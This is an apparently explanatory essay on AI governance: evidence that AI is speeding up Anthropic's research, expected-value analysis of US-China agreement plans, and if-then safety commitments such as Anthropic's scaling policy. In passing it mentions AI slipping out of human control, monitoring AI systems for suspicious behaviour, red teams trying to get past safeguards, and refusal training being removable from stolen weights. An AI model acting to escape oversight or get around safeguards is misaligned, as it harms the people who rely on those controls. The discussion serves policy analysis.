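AECI measures tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself cautions that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Epoch's study has the same weakness, because the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. METR responds that it claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks, and that AECI has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

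That is a better defence of METR's claim than of the forecast. Deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing time is not a well-specified task, yet a superhuman AI researcher would have to do it better than the best human researchers. The objection is weaker for the automated coder, because much of programming has a clear test of success.

Critics can also point out that METR studied one company. With all developers included, the overall pace falls to 1.4x, which gives an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.3x if AI's share is still 80%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading.

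Only one company has to build the first superhuman AI researcher, so the objection matters less for the forecast of when that will happen. It matters more for a plan that relies on competitors staying behind, because METR's report gives no comparable figures for the unreleased models of OpenAI or Google. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added evidence on 20 November from METR's evaluations of public models, which other researchers can test for themselves. They also say in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

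The most serious difficulty is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could disclose only what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month and may have benefited from a reputation for fast progress, although a finding of fast progress also strengthens the case for regulating the company.

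Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the danger METR is worried about. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

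His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't make the estimate easier to check. Much of the reasoning behind AI's 80% share is not public, but a sceptical reader can partly get around this by working from the published benchmark growth of 1.9x and its interval. If the share were only 50%, a doubled pace would still imply an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.4x.

Outsiders can't make up for the missing evidence on bottlenecks in a similar way. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Anthropic removed that analysis too, and a forecast for 2027 depends more on bottlenecks than on AI's exact share. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress. Outsiders would learn most from that analysis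 if it included what Anthropic expects to run short of first.

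## Plans that need an agreement or one actor to succeed

Suppose a ministry can afford one AI programme. It could train inspectors and draft rules for an agreement between the United States and China. This preparation would be worth 10 units if the two governments sign and nothing if they don't. Or it could spread the money over work worth 4 units whether or not they sign. If the chance of signing is p, the first option is worth 10p on average, so it is better only when p is above 0.4.

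In general, if the fitted plan is worth s when the assumption holds and f when it fails, and the hedged plan is worth h either way, the break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{h-f}{s-f}$$

| Fitted plan if the assumption holds | Fitted plan if it fails | Hedged plan | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | −10 | 4 | 70% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5% |

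Two advisers can both put the chance of an agreement at 20% and still choose different plans. One may think a failed attempt would leave the world worse off, as in the third row, while the other thinks every alternative is nearly worthless, as in the last row. Much of the argument about ambitious AI treaties is about how bad failure would be and how good the alternatives are, although participants often talk as if they were arguing about the odds.

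### When the plan changes the odds

The ministry's programme might make an agreement more likely, because trained inspectors remove one reason to refuse. If the chance of an agreement is 30% without the programme and 45% with it, the programme is worth 4.5 and the ministry should choose it. A plan should be valued using the probability of success if it is carried out. A plan can also make its own success less likely. A government that has publicly made its whole plan depend on a deal has a weak bargaining position, because the other side can demand more.

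Raising the odds is worth little to a planner who stays below the threshold. The ministry gains nothing from an increase from 10% to 25%, because it keeps its hedged plan. An increase from 35% to 45% makes it switch, for a gain of half a unit. Above the threshold, every ten points are worth a full unit. Ten ministries that each add five points could together raise the chance from 10% to 60%, but each would see no reason to act if it considered only its own contribution.

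### When the decision can wait

If the ministry could pay one unit to wait a year and learn for certain whether the governments will sign, it would then always choose the right programme. On average, waiting is worth

$$10p + 4(1-p) - 1 = 3 + 6p$$

which beats both programmes whenever p is between 17% and 75%. At 40%, waiting is worth 5.4 and acting now is worth 4. If the year's news points the right way only 80% of the time, the value of waiting falls to about 4.4, so most of the advantage is gone.

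The American think tank IFP proposes a policy that would let the government wait to decide whether to slow automated AI research. The government would specify in advance which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If companies passed that level, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to other work, such as new applications of existing AI. Until then, the policy would not slow their research.

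Waiting doesn't help if the preparations take longer than the warning time allows. An agreement that needs monitoring equipment can't start in 2029 if engineers only begin designing the equipment that year.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

The last three steps of assumption-based planning turn these considerations into a list of actions. For example, a plan might assume that the United States and China will sign a verified agreement by the end of 2028 and keep it.

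A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that shows whether the assumption is holding. For example, the planner might specify that by the end of 2027 each government should have let the other's engineers test monitoring equipment in at least one working data centre. If neither has, a signature within the next year looks doubtful. A friendly summit would be a poor signpost, because governments that will never sign also hold them. A signpost that gives six months' warning is also too late if the fallback takes eighteen months to set up.

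A shaping action, such as paying for verification technology, makes the assumption more likely to hold. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme needs special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a facility, checked by both sides, that can analyse the records without revealing secrets. Working verification would remove an obstacle to signing an agreement, but it wouldn't give either government a reason to want one.

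A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure. A government could pass a domestic law allowing it to stop a dangerous training run, which it would need if countries never reached an agreement or the agreement collapsed. The law may also be a shaping action, making an agreement more likely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects US regulation to slow China as well, since Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

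### The agreement in AI 2040

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's recommendation. In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president adopts the plan in 2029. The two countries declare their computing power and stop training new models while they negotiate. They then resume training under joint rules that require companies to publish their algorithms and training methods, but not the finished models' weights, which are the numbers a model needs to run.

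In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI under a limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop at roughly the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

Astral Codex Ten explains how the governments would check on each other. Since only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, inspectors can follow every new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of them. The chips would go to licensed sites, where the other country's auditors could see how they were being used. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

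That leaves 1.5% of the chips for a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post quotes a passage from the scenario that puts the chance of a secret project both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win at less than 10%. The reader objects that China might cheat anyway, because signing would slow America down even if the secret project failed. The estimate covers only whether cheating would succeed, and the chance that someone tries could be much higher.

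The scenario also outlines what America could do instead, and Zvi lists these options in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The last column of the table below gives the assumption that each option seems to depend on most.

| Plan | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A | America and China agree to slow down | The agreement lasts until about 2040 |
| B | America sabotages rival projects to gain time | Sabotage works and doesn't start a war |
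| C | The leader uses up its lead on safety work | The lead is long enough |
| D | Everyone races | AI developed at full speed turns out safe |
| S | Everyone stops | The halt lasts until someone knows how to continue safely |

Plan A also depends on AI doing most of the alignment research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but that a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could plausibly do the research in a few years. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Nate Soares expects humans who work with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. So the plan could fail even if an agreement lasts as long as intended.

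### The plan's odds

80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the probability of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique by Friedman, reports 3–15% for Plan A. The looser wording in the 80,000 Hours figure may explain part of the difference. Friedman also reports that the project's own analysis found about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

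If the yearly hazard is constant, a 48% chance over ten years implies

$$h = 1 - 0.52^{1/10} \approx 6.3\%$$

| The agreement has to last | Years from 2029 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Until expert-level AI in 2035 | 6 | 68% |
| Until superintelligence in 2040 | 11 | 49% |
| Until 2050, if alignment takes ten years longer | 21 | 25% |

Counting from 2026, when the project published the plan, gives 14 years and a 40% chance, which is too low because the agreement can't collapse before anyone has signed it. The last row matters because the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. However, the constant hazard is assumed for convenience, and a seriously impaired agreement might still slow AI down.

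If the 5–20% is the chance that the governments sign, the chance that they sign and the agreement lasts until 2040 is about 2–10%. If it is the chance that the whole plan succeeds, it already includes the risk that the agreement collapses, and multiplying it by the chance of survival would count that risk twice.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% even with Plan A in place. He still recommends it because he thinks racing would more likely than not end with humans losing control. If racing carries a 60% risk, an illustrative figure consistent with his view, each percentage point of probability shifted from racing to Plan A lowers the total risk by 0.45 percentage points (60% minus 15%, times 1%).

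That can justify arguing for the plan, but an agency deciding how to spend its whole budget has to do the break-even calculation. At a probability of 5–20%, it shouldn't prepare only for an agreement unless it thinks its other options are almost worthless.

### The politics the scenario takes for granted

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't just assume the political change the policy depends on. In the scenario, an alarmed president quickly makes the AI companies comply and commits the country to a decade of inspections. A real president would need money and laws from Congress, Senate consent for a formal treaty, and court victories against data centre owners. Friedman also says that the project's own assessment lists core inspection and monitoring work as not started or not on track, yet the scenario goes from prototypes to near-total coverage in about three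 years.

A deal between the United States and China may be impossible. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make the United States refuse. China would see a deal that kept the United States decisively ahead as containment. Better verification can't solve this, because it only helps governments check compliance with a deal they both already want.

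The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A is a recommendation. The plan deliberately assumes that America makes wise choices, but has China and other countries act in their own interests. Zvi quotes Kokotajlo telling Axios that it is good to recommend what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. Zvi adds that political limits can move suddenly, as they did when governments imposed COVID lockdowns.

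The reply is a fair defence of publishing the plan, but it doesn't make an agreement more likely. It also leaves the American half of the assumption untested, because the story examines what China would do if America offered a deal but not what would lead America to offer one. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement also noticed that the scenario omits a government takeover of the AI companies, an option with strong political motives behind it.

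In the scenario, China agrees to a deal partly because it is losing, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up. But America would then be more interested in a deal. Because the gap between American and Chinese models affects the two governments' willingness in opposite ways, a planner can't use it to judge whether a deal is becoming more likely without knowing which government is more reluctant.

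*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different objection, that the plan has few procedures for joint decisions. In its reply, the AI Futures Project accepted that governments would have to handle many disputes case by case, said that even this would improve on the status quo, and invited proposals for a better structure. This lack of procedures probably affects the hazard rate more than the chance of signing. Vague terms are often easier to sign, but every dispute the parties have no way to settle gives one of them another reason to leave.

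### What a collapse would leave behind

A failed agreement could be worth 2 units or −10, depending on what the parties build while it lasts. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that computing power and banned software techniques would accumulate during the 2030s. A single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared such a project would be tempted to start first. The number of companies and countries able to run one would also keep growing. Kokotajlo accepts the danger and says that a race after the agreement collapsed might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as a race today.

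The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, where each could easily seize or destroy the other's. If the agreement ended, the new computing power would be gone, and the race would resume roughly where it had stopped. This is a hedging action, but it is also a shaping action, because a country that leaves the agreement loses its investment. Friedman thinks it could backfire, since a government that expects to lose its data centres might strike first or act on a false alarm.

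*A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, considers building more data centres a good idea only if secret projects are a serious concern, verification is reliable, and the destruction mechanism is reliable. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, all three would hold about half the time. The last two are unlikely to be independent, because both depend on trustworthy inspectors to count chips and confirm that they have been destroyed.

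Partial failure might also not be so bad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Zvi quotes, says the plan is reasonably robust to lower-quality implementation because verification and transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. This is most plausible for an agreement that lasts only a few years. Davidson's objection is much stronger by 2036, with far more computing power in the world.

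### A halt instead of a slowdown

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would keep today's useful AI applications but halt all work that advances the frontier, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. The halt could last decades, since the science is immature and large neural networks are hard to understand.

The researchers set out the assumptions that distinguish their plan from others, draft the full text in fifteen articles, and suggest steps that governments and others could take now. They also acknowledge downsides, including losses for industry and financial markets and the risk that verification leaks sensitive information. A reader can therefore disagree with a particular premise or clause, which is harder to do with a story.

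Plan A assumes that companies can reach expert-level AI safely and that this AI will help more than it endangers. The draft agreement doesn't need that assumption, but it needs more time. At the 6.3% yearly hazard, a halt has only a 14% chance of lasting thirty years. The hazard would have to be about 2.3% for an even chance. The hazard may differ between the two plans, though. A halt leaves a cheater with less to build on and therefore further to go. But it also forgoes the enormous economic growth that gives Plan A's signatories a reason to stay.

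*A short summary of AI 2040* says much the same. Plan A's team would prefer a halt to the extent that an agreement is stable and more capable AI adds little to safety research, but they think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. One team member wrote under the project's announcement that a halt "might even be better than Plan A". The two groups could narrow their disagreement if each estimated the yearly chance that each agreement collapses.

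### A country that is certain to get there alone

A country that stops without an agreement risks letting a rival go ahead. The case for stopping alone is strongest when no rival can build the technology, because the usual argument for racing then doesn't apply.

Suppose, in invented units, that superintelligence is worth 10 to the country that builds it safely and −5 to its rival. A catastrophe is worth −20 to both, and a world without superintelligence is worth 4 to both. If either country builds superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe is 30%.

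| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Build it first | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Hold back, and the rival can't build it | 4 |
| Hold back, and the rival builds it | −0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −9.5 |

A country that is certain to be the only one capable should hold back, because holding back is worth 4 and going ahead is worth 1. With these values, it should hold back whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. A country with a capable rival should hold back alone only if the rival has less than about a 22% chance of going ahead. An agreement is valuable because it lowers that chance, and anything else that lowers it is valuable too.

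In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, whereas a country's own AI might well turn on it. If the chance of catastrophe were only 1%, building first would be worth 9.7, so a leader sure of winning would have no selfish reason to stop. The case for restraint therefore depends as much on the danger from the technology as on the rival.

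A country that is certain it has no capable rival today may have one in five years, so it has to use that time to reduce the danger or negotiate. The people who decide for the country may also not share its interests. A president or chief executive who would personally gain from superintelligence might value it at much more than 10.

### Relying on one careful company

Plan C needs no treaty. If somebody is going to build dangerous AI, the argument goes, it is better that the company in front is a careful one, because it can stop at the crucial moment and spend its lead on safety. Anthropic has long justified building frontier models on similar grounds. For the full plan to work, several things have to be true. The chances here are invented:

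| Condition | Chance, given the ones above |
|---|---|
| The careful company is ahead when dangerous AI becomes possible | 40% |
| Its lead is long enough for the safety work | 30% |
| It recognises the danger in time | 60% |
| It slows down, whatever its investors and government want | 50% |

The product is about 4%. The last figure may well be too low, since a company with a long lead can be patient. The second condition looks hardest to meet. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year even with help from AI, and Chinese models have on average trailed American ones by about seven months. The gap between two American companies may be even shorter.

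Supporters can reply that a careful company is useful even if it never gets to use a lead. It can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are affordable, and tell governments what is coming. If this work is worth 3 units when the company never uses a lead, the break-even probability against a hedge worth 4 falls from 40% to 14%.

However, a strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The company also has to judge its own strategy. Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose an agreement and find arguments for why a strategy that increases their own power is best for humanity. A careful company might resist this temptation better than most, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has, and its staff may not notice if they give in.

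A company that succeeded in staying ahead and solving alignment would have more power than any company has ever had, and might choose the values of the most capable AI in secret. Anyone alarmed by that has reason to score success at less than 10.

A government can't fully rely on one of these plans as a backup for the other. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research and competitors could catch up, so if the agreement failed, no company would have a lead left to use. Protecting a leader's secrets makes it harder to offer China terms that might persuade it to negotiate. An official who wants to keep both options open can fund work that helps with either, such as safety research and better testing, and delay the decision about publishing algorithms for as long as possible.

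### Preparing functions instead of choosing a future

Defence ministries faced a similar choice after the Cold War, when they no longer knew which enemy to prepare for. Many of them adopted capability-based planning, and the United States made it the basis of its 2001 defence review. The planner lists a range of possible futures, works out which functions a government would need in each, and pays first for the functions that recur. (The capabilities here are the government's, not an AI model's.)

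| Function | The agreement holds | The agreement collapses | One company is far ahead | AI progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating large stocks of AI chips | Checks each side's declarations | Shows who could race | Shows how long a lead might last | Little use |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Shows when to raise the ceiling | Warns of a crisis | Gives an outside check on the company | Still catches misuse |
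| Restoring hospitals and power after a cyberattack | Useful | Essential | Useful | Useful |
| Stationing inspectors in foreign data centres | Essential | None | None | None |

The ministry would pay for the first three rows before the last, even if it hoped for an agreement. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* selects policies in a similar way. Each policy has to cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. It also must not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The 23 that pass cover seven areas, including transparency, the government's own expertise, verification technology and resilience.

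The approach also answers a complaint about Plan A from Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error, and insists that the opposite is true. Whoever is right, a government that has bought general functions can change its forecasts without starting again.

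A ministry that builds general functions is never as well prepared as it could have been. Suppose the agreement has a 20% chance, a careful company with a long lead has a 30% chance, and there is a 50% chance of neither. If a plan fitted to one case is worth 10 in that case and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 2 for the agreement and 3 for the company. General functions worth 4 in every case are the best choice, but if the agreement comes, the ministry gets 4 instead of 10. Almost every function is useful in some future, so the list of functions also tends to grow until somebody sets a budget.

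A more serious worry is that general functions may be worth much less than 4 in the future that matters most. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours defensive technologies such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics because they are worth having whether or not superintelligence comes soon. Zvi agrees that they are worth pursuing but thinks they won't be enough if it does. If he is right, a government that adopted only low-regret measures would be well prepared for other futures but not for the early arrival of superintelligence, which is the most dangerous one.

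For that reason, a low-probability plan can be worth some money now even if it isn't worth the whole budget. Suppose the agreement has a 10% chance, and the ministry can switch to the fitted plan later only if verification equipment already exists. The option to switch is worth 0.6 units on average, because it gains 6 units one time in ten. If the equipment costs 0.2 units to develop, the ministry should develop it. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, which is small next to what the largest AI companies spend on data centres in a year.

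## Commitments that take effect when a capability appears

An official who can't tell whether a dangerous capability will arrive in 2027 or 2035 can still decide what should happen when it does. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated protective measure once someone observes a stated capability or event (the trigger). It also needs a test that would detect the trigger and someone who can enforce the promise.

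People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear can support the same commitment. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter (2025), points out that anyone who thinks the danger is far off or imaginary has little reason to object, because the measure won't take effect if they are right. But some AI developers have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told Painter that a company that small might have to halt its research to build the required security.

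Karnofsky (2024) explained the idea for policy-makers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He had worked on it with METR in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first company policy of this kind that September. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### An adviser for weapon makers

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could replace a human expert in advising people on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A capable enough AI adviser might allow people who want to make one to do so without being experts themselves.

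Karnofsky's trigger is a model that gives a malicious user a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but a real commitment would have to specify it.

He describes four kinds of test:

| Test | What it can show | Problem |
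|---|---|---|
| Novices try to make and release a real weapon, some with the AI and some without | Whether the model has the capability | Far too dangerous to run |
| Novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute | Roughly the same | Slow and expensive |
| Novices get advice from a human expert by chat | Which steps need an expert, so that researchers can write quicker tests | Nothing directly about any AI model |
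| The model answers questions about chemistry and biology | A poor score suggests that the capability is absent | A good score doesn't show that it is present |

The protective measure sets two conditions. The developer may offer the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Both conditions are necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A separate team checks the first condition by trying to get past the safeguards, and approves them only if it fails. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even store the model, so in practice it would have to pause when warning signs appear.

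Enforcement was the least developed part of these commitments. In 2024 companies relied on their own boards and on plans for outside audits. Karnofsky hoped formal standards and then regulation would follow, because he didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. According to Anthropic (2026), California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. That is a weaker requirement than having to stop at a fixed trigger.

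### What the commitment still assumes

The commitment works only if the test detects the capability in time and the developer either has the measure ready or is willing to wait for it. Suppose the test has a 70% chance of working and the measure has a 60% chance of being ready. A developer with the measure ready uses it 95% of the time, but one without it pauses only 20% of the time. The chance that the commitment protects anyone is then

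$$0.7 \times (0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.2) \approx 0.46$$

Raising the chance of readiness to 90% would increase the total to 61%, while doubling the developer's willingness to pause would increase it only to 51%. With these invented numbers, early preparation helps more than a firmer promise because a prepared developer rarely has to pause.

Detecting these capabilities is getting harder. Painter says that developers should give a model increasingly hard tasks until it fails, because only failures show the limits of its ability. But even research tasks that take a person a full day looked likely to become too easy for AI soon. He suggests that future triggers might use other evidence, such as how much a company's researchers rely on AI, or reports of incidents. Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance. In a 2024 review of its own record, Anthropic admitted that some of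 its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

How often a developer tests also matters. In the same review, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Suppose the first warning sign appears at a random point between two tests, four months before the dangerous capability. With tests every six months, there is a one in three chance that the capability arrives before the next test, whereas tests every three months always give the developer at least one month's warning.

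### Counting back from the measure

If a safeguard takes 12 months to build and tests give four months' warning, work has to begin eight months before the first warning:

$$\text{head start} = 12 - 4 = 8 \text{ months}$$

The developer can't test whether that moment has come, so it has to either forecast it or wait for the warning and then pause for eight months after the capability arrives. That pause would be longer than the average lead of American models over Chinese ones, which has been seven months.

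Suppose a developer puts the chance that the capability arrives within 12 months at 10%, within 18 months at 20%, and within 24 months at 35%:

| Work begins | Safeguard ready | Chance that the capability arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | In 12 months | 10% |
| In 6 months | In 18 months | 20% |
| In 12 months | In 24 months | 35% |
| At the first warning | 8 months after the capability | 100% |

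A developer that will accept a one in five chance of having to pause can wait six months before it starts. Under the commitment, the developer still needs a date forecast, but the part that matters is the chance of an early arrival rather than the median. Forecasters may find the early dates easier to agree on, as the AI Futures Project's three forecasters did for the automated coder.

Karnofsky still expected companies to predict roughly when their models would reach the trigger, then hire enough people to have the safeguards ready. Anthropic's experience suggests that this can work. Its 2023 policy named a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic published plans for these protections in October 2024 and put them into effect in May 2025.

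Developers can also gain time by acting when tests show that the capability is near. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" for this purpose, but the company found that its methods couldn't confidently predict how far away a capability was. A margin in capability also gives less warning when progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, four months' warning becomes two. The safeguard still takes 12 months to build, so the necessary head start grows from eight months to ten. A developer whose research is accelerating therefore has to reconsider its preparations for all its other triggers.

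### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development and release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain that promise.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it had found the triggers much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but those results were ambiguous too, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Second, it said that American politics had turned against regulation. Third, it said that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements.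 A RAND report describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe two further arguments. Anthropic thinks that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause.

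The promise had never been unconditional. Karnofsky's 2024 paper recommends an escape clause for cases where a competitor without similar safeguards is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and a later version extended it to cases where any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression the company had bound itself.

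Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards than before and will add more only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had none. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to try to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. It also began publishing nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

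Williams and Freund worry most that, without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A report that admits high risk and then justifies a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open, and that Anthropic still evaluates its own work. Even so, they came to see the change more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep.

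Their defence is persuasive about honesty, but the new policy gives the public less protection than the old one appeared to offer. The condition of a clear lead may also rarely be met. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's 2023 framework, as Karnofsky describes it, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing a model only if it was rated high or below. In September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the critical level for cyberattacks, and began a limited release that month.

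Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released such a model only if safeguards had brought its rating down to medium. The company has since revised its framework, so the old rules can't establish whether it broke a promise. But the case illustrates why a commitment has to state whether the rating applies before or after safeguards. The rating after safeguards describes what an ordinary customer could do with the model, while the rating before safeguards is a better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

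### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

Anthropic's policy also has a trigger for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. In version 3.0, this was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress.

The two readings differ greatly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about four to nine times as fast. The multiple is this high because faster algorithmic progress has to make up for computing power that grows no faster than before, and because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

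Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the current policy, which counts progress as doubled if a single year brings what would otherwise take two years "at baseline". Anthropic must "observe or expect" this pace, and three conditions apply:

- The baseline takes account of both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
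- The automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic would also reach the threshold if a single model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company said in November that its newest released model did not seem close to being able to do this.

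| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration is below twofold |
| September | Anthropic's system card | No sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI |
| 2 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
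| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's revised prospectus | The company has met it |

Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name, and had not seen the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. METR was more cautious. It calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so crossing an early warning threshold doesn't mean disaster is close.

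METR's central estimate for October was exactly at the threshold, with a wide margin of error, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the threshold was reached. Some of the disagreement may also be about what has to double. The AI Futures Project estimates AI's own contribution at 1.7x. That would not meet a test that required AI alone to double the pace, but it could meet the current one, which requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling.

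Zinner reports that Anthropic based its decision of 10 November on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with the previous day's system card, which assessed a single model. It makes sense to allow expectations because benchmark scores show faster research only after the research has produced a model, and Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice an acceleration until after it happened. But the trigger is now itself a forecast, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it had METR remove forecasts about future models from the published assessment.

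The policy commits Anthropic to pursue its published safety goals, but the decision does not oblige it to pause. The goals include keeping central records of all critical development work, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and testing its safeguards more thoroughly. The policy also recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the revised prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

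Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic voluntarily postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The postponement shows some willingness to give up time, but six weeks is less than a fifth of the eight-month pause in the earlier example, and no outsider could have required it.

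### Applying old triggers to new models

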